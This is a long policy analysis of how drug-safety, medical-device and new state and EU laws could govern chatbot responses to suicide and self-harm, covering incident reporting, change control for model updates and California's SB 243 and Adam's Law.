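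Later analyses mostly agreed that suicidality rose but differed on how much. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites one that used other statistical methods and found suicidality in 3% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* describes another, with more trials, that found an increase of only 0.7 percentage points, or one extra case of suicidal thoughts or attempts for every 143 young people treated. One in every eight benefited from the treatment.

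On those figures, about 18 patients benefit for each extra case, which seems to favour treatment, although relief from symptoms and a suicide attempt are not equivalent outcomes. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* also disputes the benefit, arguing that fluoxetine was the only one of the drugs shown to help depressed young people. Better trial data would not fully settle the disagreement, because whether the risk is acceptable depends on how someone weighs these outcomes.

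The warning may have left more young people with untreated depression by frightening families and doctors away from treatment. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* examines whether the warning did more harm than good. Lu and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2014 that antidepressant use among adolescents in 11 US health plans fell by about 31% after the warnings and the news coverage of them. Their proxy for suicide attempts, based on diagnosis codes, rose by about 22%, but suicides did not measurably change.

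Critics objected that the proxy included many events that were not suicide attempts and missed many that were. Comparing the years before and after a warning also cannot separate its effect from other changes at the time. So the fall in prescribing is well supported, but the claim that the warning increased suicidal behaviour is much less certain. A prominent warning on a chatbot could cause similar harm if it put off people who would tell nobody else about their suicidal thoughts.

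### Two warnings that FDA withdrew

In 2009, FDA required a boxed warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal behaviour and other psychiatric symptoms. The reports were hard to interpret because smokers have a higher suicide rate than non-smokers and giving up nicotine can cause low mood. FDA therefore required a trial, EAGLES, which randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo for 12 weeks.

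About half the participants had a current or past psychiatric disorder, which put them in the group of most concern. In this group, 6.5% of those on varenicline had a moderate or severe psychiatric event, compared with 4.9% on placebo. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.4 percentage points lower with varenicline to 3.6 points higher, so the trial did not rule out a modest increase. Among participants without a psychiatric history, the rate was 1.3% on varenicline and 2.4% on placebo.

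FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, more than seven years after requiring it. The trial's result was strong evidence against the large effect the reports had suggested, but weaker evidence about suicide, because the main measure combined many symptoms, most of them unrelated to suicidality. The only suicide in the trial was in the placebo group, and one death is far too few for a comparison.

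The most recent review concerned GLP-1 drugs, which lower blood sugar and reduce appetite. Three of them, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, had carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour since they were approved for weight loss, based on experience with older weight-loss medicines. FDA began to investigate further in July 2023, after receiving reports about patients on GLP-1 drugs. Its first look at the trials found no association, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain.

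FDA (2026) then combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had taken a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidality, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. FDA also examined insurance records from 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes medicine. After adjusting for initial differences between the groups, it found no increase in intentional self-harm among those taking GLP-1 drugs.

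Comparing only people who had diabetes and had just started a new medicine reduced confounding, but it meant that the study did not directly cover people who take the drugs only to lose weight. FDA partly addressed this by checking patients who had both diabetes and obesity, and again found no increase. Its announcement gave no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how small an increase the review could have detected. Still, two methods with different weaknesses produced the same result, and on 13 January 2026 FDA asked the companies to remove the warning.

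### What carries over to chatbots

The GLP-1 review took 30 months from the start of the further investigation to the request to change the labels, and the drugs stayed the same throughout. At the pace of 2026, the default model for free ChatGPT users would change about a dozen times during such a review, so the result would describe models that most people no longer used. A slow study could still answer a general question, such as whether confiding in chatbots makes people less likely to seek help elsewhere. But a developer needs evidence within days to find out whether last week's update made the answers worse.

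Drug reports also use lot numbers, which are similar to version numbers. Investigators use them to find out whether a reaction comes from one faulty batch or from the medicine itself. A company can normally pool reports from different lots because the lots should be identical, but chatbot versions differ by design.

Drug safety depends heavily on prescribers, who know the diagnosis, may notice a change in the patient, can report it and are supposed to act on new warnings. The monitoring schedule in the 2004 warning depends on a clinician to follow it. Most people who use a general-purpose chatbot have nobody in this role, so the developer would have to do more of the monitoring itself and collect complaints from users and families, which is the idea behind proposals for a Yellow Card scheme for chatbots. But a developer can correct the product directly, without relying on anyone to read a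 label.

The requirement for an identifiable patient is hard to apply to anonymous accounts. Under FDA's guidance, a username alone does not show that a real patient exists. A user who mentions being 19 would formally qualify, but might be writing a story. Asking for proof of identity would discourage people from confiding in the chatbot, and for many purposes a regulator would not need it. Where local rules require reports of medication errors caught before they reach a patient, those reports are already exempt from the patient requirement. A law could treat dangerous chatbot answers the same way, with the developer reporting the failure without identifying the user.

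Drug companies must regularly screen the websites, forums and apps they control for adverse events. The 15-day reporting period starts when a post contains enough information for a valid case, even if no employee has read it. All of a chatbot's conversations take place on a platform its developer controls. If the developer had to treat every mention of a suicide attempt as a serious report, regulators would receive an enormous number of cases, most of them unrelated to anything the chatbot had done.

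Applying FDA's distinction between spontaneous and solicited reports to chatbots would greatly reduce the number of reports developers submit. A mother who complains that a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself is making a spontaneous report, and her suspicion is enough reason to pass it on. Someone who tells a chatbot about a past suicide attempt is not blaming the chatbot for it. If a classifier finds that message during a planned search, the closest equivalent is a solicited report, which a drug company submits only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the product caused the event. This rule would leave the developer to judge whether its own product was at fault, so a regulator would need to check a random sample of the cases the developer decided not to report.

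The PRR would be of limited use to a developer, which knows how many conversations each version has had and can calculate actual rates. It could help a regulator that receives complaints about many chatbots but has no usage figures. Requiring developers to submit those figures with their reports would be better, because the regulator could then compare rates directly.

Drug regulators can enforce all these duties because a company needs their approval to sell a medicine. FDA can withdraw that approval if the company fails to submit reports or keep the required records, which it must store for ten years. Most general-purpose chatbots reach the public without such approval, so a reporting duty for them would need a different penalty.

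## How medical device rules handle incidents and software changes

Many medical devices are now software, and their makers update them much as other companies update apps. Regulators have therefore had to decide what a company must report when its software may have hurt someone, and how much the company can change the software before they check it again. Their rules cover only products their makers intend for a medical purpose, so they exclude most general-purpose chatbots. But suppose a company sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression, and a user survived a suicide attempt with serious injuries after talking to it for several weeks.

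### Reporting deaths, injuries and near misses

In the US, the company would have 30 calendar days to report the attempt if it had information from any source reasonably suggesting that the chatbot may have caused or contributed to the injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). According to LegalFix's *Section 803.3*, a device counts as contributing if its design, its labelling or the user's own error may have been a factor. The company would therefore still have to report the attempt even if the user had ignored a notice that the chatbot was not for emergencies.

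The company must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause a death or serious injury. This rule suits chatbots because their developers rarely learn what a user did after a dangerous answer. The company might object that an occasional bad answer is normal for a language model, not a malfunction. That objection would be weaker if the company's own specifications ruled out such answers.

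Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must also report device-related deaths and serious injuries within 10 work days, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Doctors' offices and patients don't have to, so when someone uses a chatbot at home, probably only the company would have to report anything.

The company must also evaluate every complaint to see whether it is reportable. FDA counts as a complaint any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a problem with a device's safety. If a user told the chatbot that its advice had made them want to hurt themselves, that message would arguably be a complaint. The company would need a way to find such messages among millions of ordinary ones.

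EU rules are similar but mostly set shorter deadlines. *Medical Devices*, from Croatia's medicines and devices regulator, HALMED, includes the legal definitions, under which an incident can be a deterioration in a device's performance. It is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. A regression after an update could meet the definition of a serious incident before anyone was harmed. The table compares the US deadlines with those in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017).

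| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 calendar days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could have caused either | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
| Danger to public health | 5 work days, if the company must act to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| Correction to reduce a risk | Within 10 working days of starting it | Before starting it, unless it is urgent |

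The EU time limits are maximums, and a manufacturer must report a serious incident immediately once it finds a causal link "reasonably possible". If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Most suicides after chatbot use would be rated no higher than "possible" on the drug-safety scales, but that rating could still be enough to require a report under the device rules.

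Great Britain has had its own rules since 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to notify the MHRA of incidents, and of preventive and corrective actions, after a device goes on the market. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so a company that sells a device throughout the UK must comply with both.

In August 2025 the MHRA explained how incident reporting applies to digital mental health tools. Its guidance includes examples of serious incidents, chosen with help from clinicians, researchers, health service experts and people with lived experience. Among them are chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts, AI assessments that lead to the wrong diagnosis, and faults in virtual reality therapy that make symptoms worse. Given these examples, a company would struggle to argue that harm from a conversation is not a device incident. But the MHRA also cited a study that found that trials of these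 tools were inconsistent in judging whether an event was serious, expected or related to the product. Manufacturers have to make similar judgements after release, so their incident reports may be just as inconsistent.

### When a company "becomes aware"

The US deadline runs from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of an event. Under the definitions in *21 C.F.R. Subpart A*, the manufacturer becomes aware as soon as any employee learns of the event, even one who does not work in safety. The 30 days could therefore start when a customer support agent opens an email from a user's parent.

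Evidence about a chatbot may be on the company's servers for weeks before anyone reads it. A classifier is not an employee, so a flagged conversation that nobody has opened may not make the company "aware". However, the 30-day reporting period starts when the company "receives" information or otherwise becomes aware of it, which might include an unread log. FDA's guidance for medicines is clearer, because it counts unread posts on a company's own website. If a device company becomes aware only when an employee reads the conversation, a company with fewer reviewers would learn of fewer events and have fewer deadlines to meet.

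Once the 30 days have started, the company's report must include everything "reasonably known" to it, which covers any information in its possession, including the logs, and anything it could learn by testing the device. For a chatbot, this would presumably include the full conversation, the version that answered and the results of rerunning the same messages. The company also has to investigate the cause of each event and explain any gaps in the report.

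The five-day deadline can start without a new complaint. Under eCFR's section on five-day reports, a company can learn from trend analysis that it must act to prevent substantial harm. For example, a chatbot company's weekly figures might show that an update had tripled the number of dangerous answers. If those answers counted as malfunctions, the company might have five work days to tell the FDA, even if it knew of no injury.

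### Watching for a rising trend

Most undesired responses would not be serious enough for individual reports, but the EU rules cover some of them through trend reports. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could make the risks unacceptable compared with the benefits. It must specify the expected frequency, the observation period and the statistical method beforehand, so it can't choose a convenient test after seeing the data.

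For the depression chatbot, clinicians might check a random 2,000 conversations about self-harm each week. If the company expects undesired responses in 2% of them, a normal week has about 40. Chance alone would produce 52 or more in just under 4% of weeks, so a limit of 52, based on the usual 5% significance level, would cause about two false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 61 would reduce this to about one every 20 years. The company would then almost certainly notice in the first week if an update doubled the rate to 4%, but if the rate rose to 3%, it would have slightly less than an even chance of noticing that week.

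Two thousand conversations a week is a manageable number to review, and the company can do the calculation without knowing what happened to the users, but it needs a stable definition of an undesired response. If the company changed its policy or its automated judge at the same time as the model, it would have to rescore some old conversations under the new standard before it could interpret the trend.

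### Correcting a product that people are using

A company that finds a dangerous regression will want to restore the previous version quickly. In the US, this would probably count as a "correction", which eCFR's *General Provisions* defines to include modifying or adjusting a device without physically removing it. A company that makes a correction to reduce a risk to health must report it within 10 working days of starting it. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires the report to describe what went wrong, any injuries and the number of devices affected. The company doesn't need to file a separate report if it has already included the correction in an incident report.

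Improvements that don't reduce a health risk don't have to be reported. A typical chatbot update might make answers faster, change the tone and fix a weakness in long conversations about self-harm. The company would have to report the fix but not the rest, so it would need to know what each part of the update did. If it decides not to report a correction, it must keep a record that includes its reasons, and a designated person must review them. An inspector could later check whether the company had described a safety fix as an ordinary improvement.

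The EU goes further in requiring manufacturers to inform users. A manufacturer must send them a field safety notice that identifies the product, explains the danger "without understating the level of risk" and states what they should do. The notice goes into a public database. Unless the matter is urgent, the regulator sees a draft first. A notice about a drop in the quality of answers on self-harm would be hard to word because some readers would be the people at risk. A short message that listed the affected dates and gave a way to reach a person would probably serve them better than a technical account of the failure.

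EU manufacturers must also tell regulators before investigating an incident in a way that alters the device and could affect later evaluation of the cause. For a hosted chatbot, the equivalent would be to save the model weights, system prompt, router settings and classifier thresholds before changing anything. Otherwise, the company's fix could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

### Approving changes in advance

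Reporting rules apply to an update after people have started using it, but device regulators also review some changes before release. In the US, a company generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices and check significant changes to them. If each review took three months, a company with monthly updates would always have several versions waiting.

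A predetermined change control plan avoids this by having the regulator approve a range of changes in advance. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that FDA has adopted these plans in recent years and that companies have used them mostly for software. An international forum of device regulators has since written its own guideline. The table shows what the three parts of a plan might contain for the depression chatbot.

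| Part | What it specifies | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Changes the company can make without asking again | Monthly retraining and small changes to the system prompt |
| Test protocol | How to test each change and what result it needs | 2,000 new test conversations about self-harm, with acceptable replies in at least 95% |
| Impact assessment | How the changes could affect benefits and risks, separately and together | A warmer tone may keep people in treatment but make them less willing to contact anyone else |

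Any change outside the plan goes back to the regulator. Such changes would probably include opening the chatbot to teenagers, removing its crisis referrals or switching to another supplier's model. The plan has to cover every part of the system that can alter an answer. If it covered only the model weights, the company could change the chatbot's memory or router without running the self-harm tests.

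### A monthly update with a minimum score

Suppose the company releases an update in March that scores 97%. With 2,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.3% to 97.7%, so the update is clearly above the 95% floor. April's update scores 95.4%, with an interval from 94.5% to 96.3%. It passes if only the score has to be above the floor, but fails if the whole interval does. The plan must specify which rule applies before anyone sees the results.

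The May update scores 93% and fails under either rule. The company can't release it under the plan, so users keep the previous version while the company retrains and retests the model. The company could also ask FDA to authorise the update separately, but would have to explain why a lower score was acceptable. Nobody outside the company has used the failed version, so withdrawing it is not a reportable correction.

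To keep the previous version of its chatbot, a company that builds on another developer's model would need a contract that guarantees access to the old model, since developers such as OpenAI retire models within months.

Repeated testing can also let a version below the floor pass. If a version's true rate of acceptable replies is 94%, it has about a 3% chance of scoring 95% or more on 2,000 new conversations. If the company tests ten equally good versions this way, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will pass. If it reuses the same conversations, it may end up training the model to pass that particular test. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the company to use new conversations each time and record every failure.

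A fixed floor also allows a slow decline. Successive versions that scored 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% would all pass, although the share of unacceptable replies would have quadrupled. To prevent this, the plan could also limit how far a new version may fall below the one the regulator originally reviewed. It could set separate floors for suicidal ideation and non-suicidal self-injury, since a good average can hide poor results in the smaller group.

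The April version might pass its test and still do badly with real users, so the plan should state what result in the weekly sample would make the company restore the March version. Restoring it would be a correction to a product in use, which the company would have to report within 10 working days. Any injury caused by the April version would have its own reporting deadline.

It is harder to know what a 95% score means for users. Stanford HAI's *Request for Public Comment* (2025), submitted to the FDA, compares mental health software with devices that detect an abnormal heartbeat. Developers can check a heart device against a well-defined clinical outcome. Depression and suicidal ideation are harder to measure because researchers rely mostly on self-reports. Even hospital admissions and suicides depend partly on social and cultural influences.

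The comments come from researchers at Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon University, some of whom have built a mental health test for language models. They argue that no existing benchmark is complex enough to certify a model as a therapist or demonstrate a treatment effect. Benchmarks measure what a model does, so they can't establish what happens to patients. A minimum score is still useful, since a drop from 97% to 93% on a good test is a reason not to release an update. But a regulator can't infer from a score above 95% that the chatbot prevents suicide attempts, or that 95% is the right minimum.

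### Why most general-purpose chatbots are not devices

These duties apply only if the product is a medical device, which depends on what its maker intends it for. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. If two chatbots ran on the same model and gave the same answers, but only one was sold as a treatment, only that one would be a device.

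Stanford HAI describes a legal grey zone in which companies avoid regulation by calling their chatbots "wellness" products or telling users not to rely on them for medical advice. FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk functions. As a result, FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools on the market, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

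The main argument for counting actual use is that a disclaimer doesn't change what people do. Stanford HAI cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 24% said they had used language models for mental health. Developers know about this use, and OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. At an FDA hearing in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that wellness and treatment overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient wanted FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because many young people already use them as mental health support.

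The reply is that this test would be far too broad. If use alone made a product a medical device, search engines, word processors and social media could all qualify, because people use them to look up, write about and discuss suicide. A chatbot developer might then need authorisation for an update meant to improve the chatbot's programming skills, because the same model also answers people in distress. The effect could be worse if regulators treated crisis features as evidence of a medical purpose, because a developer could then reduce its legal risk by removing them.

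This is a strong objection to regulating the whole product as a device. It is much weaker against a duty to monitor and report dangerous answers, because the developer could limit that work to conversations with self-harm signals. Also, unlike a word processor, a chatbot replies, and its reply can make things worse.

Stanford HAI proposes that companies designate a separate version of their chatbots for therapeutic use, with stricter safeguards, which would give regulators a clear product to oversee. The ordinary version would still need safeguards, because people often begin with a question about homework or work and mention suicide later, and many would never switch to the therapy version.

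### What FDA's advisers recommended

The November 2025 hearing took place at a meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives the agency outside advice. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools from the discussion. FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The committee therefore discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

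The members thought the chatbot could reach people sooner and in places with few therapists, but they worried that it would miss self-harm signals, give unsafe advice or get worse as the model changed. Before approval, they wanted trials that measured how often the chatbot missed safety events, with better comparison groups than people on a waiting list. After approval, they wanted the company to watch for declining performance and overuse, and to give patients and clinicians clear ways to report adverse events. They considered it riskier to sell the chatbot without a prescription, and riskier still to let it diagnose people by itself. For children and adolescents, they wanted stronger evidence and continuous oversight by clinicians.

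The committee also wanted to prevent a device's function from shifting away from its intended use. A similar shift has already happened in the other direction with general-purpose chatbots, which are sold for other purposes but that people use for mental health support.

Speakers disagreed about who should test a product that keeps changing. Zuckerman said evaluating one was nearly impossible, especially for an agency with so few staff. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted FDA to examine how a model might change before approving it, and warned that a company could later cite the approval to defend itself against people it had harmed. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should test continuously and FDA should audit how they did it.

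Jacobson's division of work seems the most practical for monthly updates, since FDA could hardly test every version of every product. But the auditor sees mainly what the company chose to measure. As a partial remedy, Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers could simulate crises and test the models. Stanford HAI adds that researchers must have access to the version the public uses, not the one developers offer to programmers.

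In the Therabot trial, researchers monitored all messages in near real time and intervened when necessary. The trial found strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms, but its safety results came from the chatbot and its human monitors together. Those results don't show how safe the software would be if a company sold it without the monitors.

FDA has published the committee's advice but does not have to follow it. The law firm Sidley writes in *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* that the agency is just beginning to develop a framework for these products.

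In December 2025 the European Commission proposed dividing changes to certified devices, including software changes, into those that need no prior notice, those that need no prior approval and those that must wait for approval. A manufacturer and its notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan. The proposal would also require periodic safety reports less often and put some software in lower risk classes. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious decline in health or public health threat. For a chatbot, these would mostly be dangerous answers with no known injury, and a company that updates its model monthly might replace it before the report is due.

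The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, so the 2017 regulation's shorter deadlines still applied at the start of that month.

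## What AI and chatbot laws require

Device rules exclude most general-purpose chatbots, so legislators have begun to write separate rules for them. California has passed two such laws, other US states have passed similar ones, and the European Union's AI Act covers the models behind the largest chatbots. Most of the state laws require companies to detect and respond to self-harm signals, but require little evidence of how well this works.

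### Who California's SB 243 covers

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "operator" that makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can't discuss mental health, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship.

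The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid the law just by calling its product an assistant. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong, think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026). *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. The analysis is not binding, and a company could contest it in court.

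Definitions like this one attract lobbying. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies are trying to have state chatbot laws written to exempt some of their main products. A California broadband association wanted the state to adopt New York's definition, which it considered narrower.

### A protocol as a condition of operating

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express any of these to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. SB 243 does not require a regulator to approve the protocol, and it sets no minimum for the share of self-harm signals the protocol must catch.

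The wording could discourage good answers. Companies must tell the state what they do "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, the prohibited responses would include asking someone whether they are thinking about suicide, a question clinicians look for when they rate chatbots. A cautious company might therefore train its chatbot to give a crisis number and change the subject.

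Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. It is unclear whether a single missed self-harm signal is a violation. A family could argue that the law requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation. The company could reply that it only had to maintain a protocol, and that it did.

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to refer too many people, since an unnecessary referral is unlikely to injure anyone. Lowering a classifier's threshold to catch a few more people at risk could add millions of unnecessary referrals.

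### What the annual reports leave out

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. Under the law, the report "shall include only" these items, so companies can't use it to disclose the number of conversations or the share that went wrong.

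The number of referrals a company reports can rise while its chatbot gets worse at giving them. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations with self-harm signals in one year and gives a referral in 90% of them. The next year it has 1.5 million and gives a referral in 70%. The reported number rises from 900,000 to 1.05 million, but the number of conversations without a referral rises from 100,000 to 450,000. The reported number would also rise if the company lowered its threshold and referred more people who don't need help, such as crime writers.

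A conversation in which the chatbot gives a crisis number counts toward the reported total even if the chatbot later gives a dangerous answer. Companies don't have to report undesired responses, suicide attempts or deaths, and they don't have to separate the figures by model version. Free ChatGPT users had at least four default models in 2026, so readers could not tell from a single total for that year whether one model did worse than the others.

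An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to report different numbers. These were how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The second number is a closer measure of product faults, although a chatbot may also bring up suicide when it properly checks on a user's safety.

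The draft required reporting only the number of detections, and the final law requires reporting only the number of referrals, so under neither version could outsiders calculate the share of detected cases that led to a referral. Even with both numbers, a poor detector would look good, because neither number would include the signals it missed.

Independent audits might have exposed such a detector, and the draft bill required them regularly, with a public summary of the results. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and legislators removed the audits before passing it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes.

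### "Evidence-based methods"

SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". One company might therefore count a passive wish to be dead as suicidal ideation, while another counts only explicit planning.

Hanson criticises this requirement in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Hanson argues that outside clinical settings there is no validated, highly accurate way to predict at scale who intends to harm themselves. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys during the day, but both methods depend on what people choose to disclose. Language models are also inconsistent at recognising passive suicidal ideation. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately,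 and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Hanson expects such misses to make companies' public reports inaccurate.

This objection partly rests on too high a standard. The law requires companies to measure suicidal ideation, which is easier than predicting who will act on it. The Columbia scale measures ideation by asking about it, and a company can compare its classifier's flags with clinicians' judgements, as the Ash audit did. A regulator could accept a method as evidence-based if the company had tested it this way, published its precision and recall, and repeated the test after updates. As the law stands, a company could cite an old study of a classifier it no longer uses.

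The requirement is also oddly placed in the section on annual reports, which no longer calls for any measurement of suicidal ideation. It would have been more useful alongside the count of detected ideation that the draft required. Connecticut's SB 5 instead requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to users, which is no more precise.

Hanson's privacy argument is harder to answer. A company has to infer a user's mental health to detect suicidal ideation, and Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferred health data. Oregon's chatbot law requires companies to detect intent to self-harm as well as suicidal ideation, which takes still more inference. Some laws also let people withdraw consent to the use of their sensitive data. If people who seek mental health support do so, developers will have the least data on the users their detectors most need to recognise.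 Hanson suggests clearer safe harbours, which would protect companies that balance safety and privacy in a specified way.

### A bill to stop the conversation

In February 2026, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, a California bill that originally would have required chatbots to pause some conversations for 20 minutes. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes a stricter version from April. When a user first credibly expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have to show crisis-line details and warn that a second such statement within 72 hours would stop the conversation. After a second statement, the chatbot could not reply until a human moderator had reviewed the case in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons.

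The bill's rationale was that suicidal crises often involve rumination and narrowed thinking, which an interruption may relieve. But the pause could cut off someone who had nobody else to talk to, and the warning could lead people to avoid mentioning suicide for three days. The bill also set no time limit for the review. If 10,000 Californians a week triggered a pause and each review took five minutes, 21 full-time reviewers could do the work, but if they all worked office hours, someone who wrote on Friday night might wait until Monday.

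AB 1988 would have produced much more useful records than SB 243. It would have required companies to document every crisis expression they detected, every pause and every action they took in response, and to report this information annually from 2028. The bill passed the Assembly, but GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June, including the final one. The session ended on 31 August, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), so the bill has almost certainly lapsed.

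### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply to companies that let people under 18 use their companion chatbots. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives companies two options when they determine that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm. They can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, or they can give the child a way to connect directly to a crisis line. Lecher's article instead says companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

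Parental notices must go out "as soon as practicable". A June draft set a 12-hour limit, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT, one alert arrived three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. That delay would probably have broken the 12-hour limit, but a company could argue that the alert went out as soon as practicable.

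If a company knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" that child's conversations with the chatbot, the law also requires it to notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The words "based on" could mean that the company learned of the event from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it. Under the first reading, the duties would rarely apply to a death, because the conversations would have ended before the child died. Under the second, a company could deny that its chatbot had contributed and conclude that the duties did not apply. The company doesn't have to tell a regulator under either reading.

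Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot or an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029, every two years after that, and before any substantial modification that the company's own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. The state's attorney general receives a summary of each audit, and the company must publish a shorter one. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

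The June draft was more open than the final law because it would have required annual audits, given researchers access to anonymised audit data and made the attorney general publish a yearly report. The final law does require the attorney general to open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots by 2028, and companies must let third parties report incidents to them directly. These complaints would resemble spontaneous reports in drug safety, but the law doesn't require anyone to analyse them for safety signals.

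It also appears to leave a six-month gap. On 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's rule that known minors must get a break reminder every three hours, but the new protections don't start until six months later.

### Other American laws

Nearly a dozen states have recently enacted laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm content and refer users to crisis services, according to Hanson. Most of these laws also require companies to publish referral totals or send them to a state agency, so the resulting reports share the weakness of those under SB 243. State attorneys general usually enforce the laws, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits.

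New York passed its AI companion law, S-3008C, before California passed SB 243. The New York law prohibits offering an AI companion without "reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm, but it does not require annual reports. As introduced in Congress in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. A ban could reduce minors' exposure, but it would not provide any information about how chatbots respond to adults or to teenagers who get around it.

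California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, require a handful of frontier developers to report incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found that both laws set the threshold for harm at catastrophic scale. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Suicides after chatbot use are separate incidents, so they would not meet this definition however many occurred.

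### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems must monitor them after release and report serious incidents to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a chatbot used for emotional support is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent certification. A chatbot intended only for well-being is not a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot could be one if its maker also promoted it for a medical purpose.

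The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, the device rules on incidents still apply to a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression.

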